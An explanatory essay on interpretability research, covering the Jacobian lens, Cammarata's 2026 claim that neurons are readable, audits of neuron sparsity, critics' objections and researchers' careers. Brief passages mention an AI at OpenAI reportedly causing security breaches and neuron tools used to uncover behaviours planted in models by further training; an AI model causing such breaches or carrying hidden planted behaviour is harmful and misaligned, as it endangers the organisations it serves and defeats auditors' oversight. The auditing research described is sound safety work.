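A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector would change if each number in an earlier one increased slightly. J is the average of these tables over many token positions. If J left every vector unchanged, the two lenses would be identical.

Suppose that h has only two numbers, and that U takes the score for "Dallas" from the first and the score for "Texas" from the second. If h is (2, 0.5), the logit lens ranks "Dallas" first. If later layers on average halve the first number and multiply the second by six, then J h is (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" first. The model has not yet output "Texas", but h already makes that output more likely.

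The lens relies on the same assumption as attribution patching, that later layers respond to small changes in a roughly linear way. It also uses the same average for every context. Anthropic explained in October 2026 that some token positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Ayonrinde's improved version therefore groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The improved version also adopts the R-lens's rule for the backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

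The lens depends on the residual stream, on reading intermediate vectors as predictions, and on gradients with respect to activations, all of which interpretability researchers had used in much smaller models. It doesn't need a dictionary of features. It can show that a concept is present without showing how the model computed it.

### The case for full understanding

Nanda no longer expects the original programme to succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarised his view by saying that the most ambitious vision is probably dead. DeepMind takes a milder position in writing. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would judge it by results on tasks, as it would any other method.

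Critics object to that standard. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that looking inside a model has drawbacks that other methods avoid, so comparing methods on immediate results favours whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Critics single out natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the other model never had.

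A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right about science in general, so the examples do little to settle whether interpretability should aim for full understanding. Elhage and colleagues gave a stronger reason for that aim in 2022, which is that people could then show that a model contains no harmful computation. A steering vector or a lens can't show that. DeepMind would reply that nobody knows how to understand a frontier model so fully, and that the 8% result for Sonnet 4.5 did not require it.

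Goodfire still pursues the more ambitious aim, partly through research on individual neurons. In 2026 OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied the ten curve neurons at OpenAI six years earlier.

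## The 2020 evidence re-examined, 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata wrote that he and his five co-authors on *Zoom In* had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who had sorted the curve photographs by hand at OpenAI, now works at Goodfire. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are readable, so researchers don't have to untangle the network with a sparse autoencoder before studying it. He calls this a working hypothesis, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

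### The car and the dogs

In the 2020 circuit, a clear car neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 fed several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to respond to dogs. Under the superposition interpretation, the network stores the car in a combination of neurons that have other functions, and later neurons recover it from that combination.

Suppose a car sets three dog neurons to (1, 1, 0) and a dog sets them to (1, 0, 1). A later neuron that adds the first two numbers and subtracts the third gets 2 for a car and 0 for a dog, so it can detect the car. If the network used superposition here, the later layers should contain a calculation like this. Cammarata reports that nothing in the later layers uses this combination. He now attributes the car's spread across the dog neurons to ordinary generalisation and composition, not to a car feature stored in superposition.

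Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in 2019. It was the only example they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published another. That was thin support for superposition, an idea that guided several years of research. But researchers also took superposition seriously because toy networks do store features this way when the features are rare, and because the neurons of language models seemed hard to interpret. The new interpretation of the circuit does not address either reason.

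Cammarata has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. In 2020 the team found no property shared by the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that excite the neuron. A V shape could appear in a cat's face and the front of a car, but it is harder to see how it accounts for the legs. Researchers could test the idea by drawing V shapes at many angles and measuring the neuron's response, as the team did with curves.

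### Recursive generalisation

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, and Cammarata explains most of them by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Cammarata and his co-authors had described the idea in a subsection of their 2021 article on CLIP, but at that time he had not watched neurons develop during training.

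A variation on Bricken and colleagues' example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, shows why training might produce such neurons. In this variation, the same token follows both A and B.

| The neuron fires on | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 | 0.82 |
| A and C | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 0 | ln 2 | 0.35 |

Bricken and colleagues found that grouping any two features in one neuron is better than detecting only one. Grouping two features that have the same consequence is much better still. "DIY" and "do it yourself" have similar consequences for the text that follows, so a network short of neurons benefits from grouping them.

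*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes a real case that resembles the bottom row. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raises the score of "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function judged by its output, but the texts that activate it have little in common, and an automated description based on those texts doesn't mention John.

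Shone and Dunlap therefore used the Jacobian lens to look at what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

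If two inputs count as related whenever they look alike, mean similar things or lead to the same word, a determined researcher can find a relation between almost any two. Cammarata's account needs descriptions that predict what a neuron will do on new text, because it is too easy to explain afterwards why its inputs belong together.

### InceptionV1 with a different architecture

The vision team had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and says the weak tools of the time made the result look worse. Engineers have since changed the design of deep networks to help the later layers learn. When he trained InceptionV1 with these changes, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He has put the network online so readers can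 look up its neurons and judge for themselves, as they could with Microscope.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the more informative experiment because it can distinguish between the two explanations. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, small networks should have more arbitrary mixtures than large ones. Cammarata found that the small networks had coarser neurons instead. One neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger networks it split into neurons for particular kinds.

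The result may depend on the subject matter. Many of InceptionV1's categories fall into natural groups, such as dogs, so a small network loses little by merging some of them. Language models also have to store huge numbers of rare facts that may not group as neatly, and in the toy model superposition helps most when features are rare.

Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They were coming to respond to related things, in ways that made sense. But a retrained network has different neurons, so this experiment can't directly show what the original ones were doing, including the cat and car neuron that made polysemanticity famous.

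### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI, published with Bills, Mossing and colleagues as *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, described the neuron, and then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The researchers scored these predictions against the real activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

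In 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and counted the "poles" of each neuron separately. A neuron in a modern language model multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of the cut-off at zero. The first factor, SiLU(g · x), acts as a gate, and the second, u · x, can have either sign. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u · x is −2, it is about −5.7. If g · x is −4, the gate is almost closed and the activation stays near zero. The neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by its activation, so a positive activation adds that vector to the stream and a negative activation subtracts it. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text.

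| Study | Model | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | A person's rating, from 0 to 14 | The median neuron scored 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Match between predicted and real activations | 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Number of jobs per pole | About 90% have one main job |

Of the remaining poles, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models up to the size of Kimi K3. He calls the audits preliminary.

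The model, the tools, the unit and the question all changed between the 1.7% result and the 90% result, so the increase doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become. A neuron can have one main function and still be hard to predict token by token, so many neurons that pass the 2026 test would have failed the 2023 one.

Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends heavily on thresholds, especially for weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires on 1,000 passages. The strongest 20 concern the Titanic and activate the neuron to within 20% of its maximum, and the next 80 concern other voyages. A researcher who examines only passages near the maximum sees 20 about the Titanic and records one function for the neuron. Another who examines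 the top tenth sees 100 passages, 80 of them about other voyages.

Errors can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Cammarata's tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the text before each token. Many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". In small samples that he studied more closely, he judged about 97% of neurons' strong activations to be something other than arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

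### The companion paper

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more technical account, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. Curt Tigges had earlier followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia models. Cammarata is the last of the five authors.

The researchers began with weak activations, which Anthropic's blind test of SoLU neurons had left out. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose and set the others to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss is 2, the rise is 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. That is small for so drastic a change, but it could still equal the improvement from a lot of training,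 as Gao and colleagues pointed out about autoencoders.

The researchers then group each neuron's activations by circuit, according to which earlier neurons drive them and which later ones use them. Most neurons have only one such group, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare second group for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

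Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the predictions in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It recovered 73% of what was recoverable, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
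- A model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the easiest to misread. Random text makes an easy comparison, because almost none of it will mention, say, Colorado. A neuron may also be active on very few passages. If it fires on one in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages, the judge will flag about 51 of those 1,000 passages and be right about only one. The 73% result is better evidence because the description must be accurate enough to stand in for part of the model, but it covers only strong activations.

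### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
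|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed still rose because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 24 working years to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. With good labels, nobody would have to start from scratch each time, but a person still couldn't follow an explanation with 286,000 parts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder used an average of 235 features per token, but it left a fifth of the activations unexplained, so its explanation was less complete.

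inneratom-ai also found that the companion paper's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that every token uses. Tigges and colleagues had not touched it. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and the group needed 12% when it ranked all of them together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

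Despite its title, the post does not contradict Cammarata's main claim that each neuron makes sense, because it tests how many neurons a model needs. The group's next project is a study of the 90% figure itself.

### Other researchers' objections

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. He said this in October, before the companion paper and the Anthropic Fellows' results. The claim that many neurons have short, predictive descriptions is now more than a hunch, but the claim that superposition is mostly a mistake is still one.

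Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. He also thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 million neurons in a typical layer, so about 7.6 trillion pairs of neurons could interact between two layers, and labeling every neuron would leave most of those interactions unexplained.

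Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he complained that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team at DeepMind had already moved away from full reverse-engineering for practical reasons, and readable neurons alone would not remove those reasons.

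Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so it gains if customers believe that networks are readable. But the company had also invested heavily in other methods, including parameter decomposition, so Cammarata's change of mind is harder to explain as just a sales pitch.

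The loudest praise came from OpenAI, another interested party. Sam Altman praised the essay in public, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history", according to Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. OpenAI had by then explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI therefore had good reason to hope that models can be interpreted, but its interest in Goodfire is not evidence that they can be.

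The Anthropic Fellows' posts are more independent, although Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. They use open models, so other groups can repeat the tests, and they include results that are unfavorable to neurons.

### If he is right

If most neurons have one interpretable function, there is much less reason to use sparse autoencoders or to spend thousands of processor hours on a replacement for the MLP layers. The features that autoencoders found would still be real where interventions confirmed them. For example, the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" does not depend on superposition.

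The toy model's mathematics would also hold, but it would describe a situation that real networks seldom face. Its basic version draws each feature independently at random, so the network has no related features to group together. With too few dimensions, it can only drop features or overlap them. A network that learns from photographs or text can also merge similar things.

Some findings would remain hard to explain by studying neurons one at a time. Gorton's autoencoders found features for curves that no single neuron covered, even in the early layers of InceptionV1, which the vision team had read most successfully. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count as a position along a curve in several dimensions. Dictionaries or another method for studying groups of neurons would still be useful in such cases.

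Goodfire's agents now form a guess about a neuron, test it and write it up, and the results go into a public atlas. Work on neurons would then look much like the 2020 study of curve neurons, with agents doing most of the work. Success at this scale would make explaining a whole network a more plausible goal, at a time when Lindsey has described Anthropic moving away from it.

### If he is wrong

The danger would come from the neurons that are not understood. If these make up 2% to 4% of Kimi K3's neuron poles, that is 10 to 20 million poles, and the share could be higher under a stricter threshold. An auditor who assumed that every label was complete might miss a harmful function that appears only in weak activations or in a combination of neurons. Researchers who had stopped improving autoencoders would also have to resume that work.

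Neurons could still be useful tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted by further training. In another test, they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tried hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. These uses don't require 90% of neurons to be clean, as long as enough are readable to be worth looking at.

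Researchers could help settle the larger question by repeating Adam Jermyn's 2023 rating of neurons and autoencoder features on a model such as Qwen3-32B, using blinded raters who have no stake in the answer.

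## Author lists and careers, 2020 to 2026

The circuits thread, the Distill series that opened with *Zoom In*, lists nine participants: Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Ben Egan, Gabriel Goh, Swee Kiat Lim, Chris Olah, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss. If interpretability reached frontier models mainly because trained people took it there, some of these nine should have co-written the later papers.

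### Counting names

The last column counts authors who were also on the previous Anthropic paper in the table. Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers of 2025 have the same 27 authors and share a row.

| Publication | Authors | From the circuits thread | From the 2021 framework | From the previous Anthropic paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer framework, 2021 | 25 | 1 | – | – |
| Elhage and colleagues, toy models, 2022 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
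| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model, 2023 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 26 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Cammarata, essay, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tigges and colleagues, neurons, 2026 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine people from the thread reappear. Anthropic's five author lists contain 69 different people, of whom only Olah and Carter had been in the thread. Goh was an author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on GPT-4, and Cammarata is at Goodfire. The other five wrote none of these papers.

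Author lists overlap much more from one paper to the next. Two-thirds of the 2025 authors had also worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, including seven of the eight core contributors to the circuit-tracing method. Within Anthropic, the overlap was smallest between 2022 and 2023, when the group turned to sparse autoencoders. Fourteen of the 24 authors in 2023 were on none of the earlier lists, including all five core contributors. Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda, who had developed the 2021 framework with Olah, were not on the 2023 list. So the people who did most of the autoencoder work had not written the small-transformer papers, though they could learn from colleagues who had.

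### What the lists miss

An author list can include people who did little interpretability work. The 2021 list includes staff who trained the models, ran the computing cluster or commented on drafts. Tom Henighan, the only person besides Olah on all five Anthropic lists, was one of the main builders of the software for training models in 2021. By 2024 he was the contact for the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. That paper has 26 authors, although Templeton and colleagues put the interpretability team at 18 people.

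Author lists also leave out people who helped. The 2021 framework thanks Goh, Cammarata and Voss for comments and conversations, so at least four of the nine thread participants contributed something to it. Counting shared authors on the research papers also misses mentoring, such as Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey's supervision of the two Fellows who wrote circuit-tracer.

The counts don't reflect changes in leadership either. Olah was the contact for Anthropic's 2022 and 2023 papers, Henighan for the 2024 paper and Joshua Batson for the 2025 circuit-tracing paper. The contact is only a rough sign of who directed the work, but the changes suggest that others gradually took over parts of Olah's role while he remained an author.

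The zeros for Goodfire are the most misleading numbers in the table. Curt Tigges, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis, three of the five people who wrote its neuron paper, were core contributors to the joint replication of attribution graphs that Neuronpedia published in 2025. So were Lindsey and Ameisen of Anthropic, and their colleague Batson was an author. Goodfire's researchers had therefore worked directly with Anthropic's a year before they argued for studying neurons instead.

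### Six careers

Chris Olah's career is the strongest evidence for the claim that people carried the work forward. He led the vision team, wrote the first draft of the 2021 framework and is on every later Anthropic paper in the table. Nobody else did all of this, so the field may have depended on him alone, and his career can't show that it depended on trained people in general.

**Shan Carter** is missing from Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 author lists but appears on every list from 2023. In April 2024 he, Olah, Henighan, Batson and Adam Jermyn signed the team's notice of open jobs. He was a main contributor to Microscope at OpenAI, so he probably brought Anthropic skill at making networks easy to inspect.

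**Nick Cammarata** was still at OpenAI in 2023, when he started the project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. His career is the most direct example of someone applying the 2020 way of working to models as large as Kimi K3, and that work led him to reject one of the 2020 conclusions.

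**Neel Nanda** worked on the 2021 transformer circuits framework at Anthropic, where he improved the group's understanding of how attention heads combine and analysed the small models with Chris Olah. After leaving, he recorded a three-hour video, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which he credits the whole team, "especially Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson". He then wrote TransformerLens and joined Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he was the first-listed author of Google DeepMind's explanation of its move away from full reverse-engineering.

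**Arthur Conmy** is on none of the papers in the table. He learned to trace circuits while working on Redwood's indirect-object study, automated part of the procedure in ACDC, and then joined Nanda's team at DeepMind. The 2025 statement also lists him as an author, along with Callum McDougall, who had been on Anthropic's author lists in 2024 and 2025. A count based on the circuits thread leaves Conmy out, although few people did more to spread activation patching.

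**Hoagy Cunningham** began working on sparse autoencoders outside the large laboratories. He and Logan Smith partially replicated Conjecture's early experiment. Cunningham then used OpenAI's automated descriptions to show that autoencoder features in a six-layer model were much easier to interpret than its neurons. The description method came from a project that Cammarata had started, though he and Cunningham did not coauthor a paper. By April 2024 Cunningham was writing for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and he is an author of the 2024 and 2025 papers on Claude.

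All six kept working on interpretability, so they are a favourable sample. Five thread participants disappear from these lists, which is a stronger reason not to assume that training in 2020 usually led to work on frontier models.

### A larger team with different backgrounds

Anthropic hired ten people for interpretability during 2023 and had a team of 17 by April 2024. It estimated that the whole field then had perhaps 50 full-time positions, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic. If all ten recruits stayed, at most seven of the 17 had been on the team before 2023.

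Many had first trained in other sciences. Trenton Bricken was already studying sparse representations as a doctoral student in systems biology. His first doctoral paper related attention in transformers to a 1980s theory of human memory, and a later one showed that training with noise makes a network's activity sparse. He recalls turning down a national research fellowship for a residency at Anthropic. Batson had trained in pure mathematics and worked on genomics and microscopy. Jermyn had been an astrophysicist.

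Goodfire also recruited from language research. Jack Merullo, who had traced a shared circuit in GPT-2 medium with colleagues at Brown University, led a paper on memorisation that Goodfire lists among its November 2025 research.

These backgrounds are evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people learned a skill on small models and then applied it to large ones. Bricken brought knowledge that the circuits group needed but had not developed. Anthropic's later work combined his kind of background with Olah's.

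### Compute and access to models

Few of the original nine went on to work on frontier models, so the claim should be only that a small number of trained people taught others, and that the work on large models would have gone differently without them. Compute is the most obvious rival explanation. Only a company with a frontier model can freely examine its activations, and Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. Many of the credits in their paper are for engineering, such as splitting one autoencoder across several processors.

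The best test would be a laboratory with a frontier model and ample compute but nobody from the earlier interpretability work. If it produced comparable results, compute would be a better explanation than the researchers' earlier experience. The companies that built the best-known large dictionaries of 2024 can't provide this test, because Anthropic had Olah and Carter, OpenAI had Goh, and Google DeepMind had Nanda.

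Two outside groups used transcoders to draw graphs for single prompts before Anthropic did, and Ameisen and colleagues describe that work as the most similar to their own. Outsiders developed much of the method despite a shortage of compute, but compute did limit who could apply the method to Claude. Compute therefore explains where the work on frontier models happened better than it explains which methods people used there.

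### Money

Funding and people are hard to separate as explanations for which research carried forward, because much of the funding pays salaries. Cases where a researcher continued the same work under a different funder can help separate them. Lee Sharkey did this when he moved from Apollo to Goodfire. His case favours people as the explanation, though he might have had to stop if nobody had funded him.

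OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are harder to interpret. The Information reported that Altman was interested in Cammarata, which suggests that OpenAI was willing to pay for a particular researcher, but it may have wanted Goodfire's software as much as its staff. The terms of a deal would help to show which mattered more, for example whether the offer depended on particular researchers staying or was for a licence to use the tools.

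### Imported mathematics

Superposition and sparse autoencoders both have older sources. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was not a new idea. They linked it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements, and to population codes in neuroscience, where many cells together represent one thing. Templeton and colleagues described superposition as arguably a matter of taking such ideas seriously for neural networks. Researchers had already applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words, and at least one group had used a sparse autoencoder.

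If the mathematics was enough, people who knew it but had no connection to the circuits work should have got similar results. The 2021 study of transformers by Zeyu Yun, Bruno Olshausen and colleagues is close to a test of this. But according to Bricken and colleagues, its dictionary was undercomplete, with fewer entries than the activations had dimensions. Undoing superposition requires more entries than dimensions.

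This suggests that the circuits group gave researchers a reason to use the mathematics differently. This is only one case, though, and the 2021 group may have kept its dictionary small for practical reasons. The mathematics also came into the thread through one of its members, Goh, who had studied how networks represent concepts as directions. Templeton and colleagues name Goh as one of the early sources of the modern idea of superposition.

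### Independent discovery

Training in the circuits group matters less if other groups would have found the same things anyway. A result that another group reached first, without sharing staff or building on the circuits papers, would be evidence that they would have.

Sparse autoencoders only partly meet this standard. Conjecture's team shared no authors with Anthropic's papers, but its experiment was a response to the toy models of superposition. Bricken and colleagues credit the team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one option among several. Anthropic would probably have reached the same method without Conjecture, perhaps later, but it is less clear that Conjecture would have looked for it without Anthropic's toy models.

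The return to neurons is a stronger case. Arora and three colleagues published their results on neurons in January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay, and none of them had been part of the circuits thread. Tigges and colleagues also cite a series of studies from 2021 onwards by researchers who had never stopped treating neurons as meaningful units. Someone else would probably have made a large part of Cammarata's argument about language models if he had not. His re-examination of the 2020 car circuit depended more on his having been part of the thread.

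Activation patching is the clearest case of a method that came from outside the circuits thread. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the 2020 study of gender bias, the 2022 work on editing facts in GPT-2 XL and the 2024 work on circuits made of sparse features, none of which has an author from the circuits thread. His career shows the same kind of continuity as Olah's, since he worked on the method as it moved from neurons and attention heads to learned features. This supports the idea that trained people carried the methods forward, though Belinkov came from language research.
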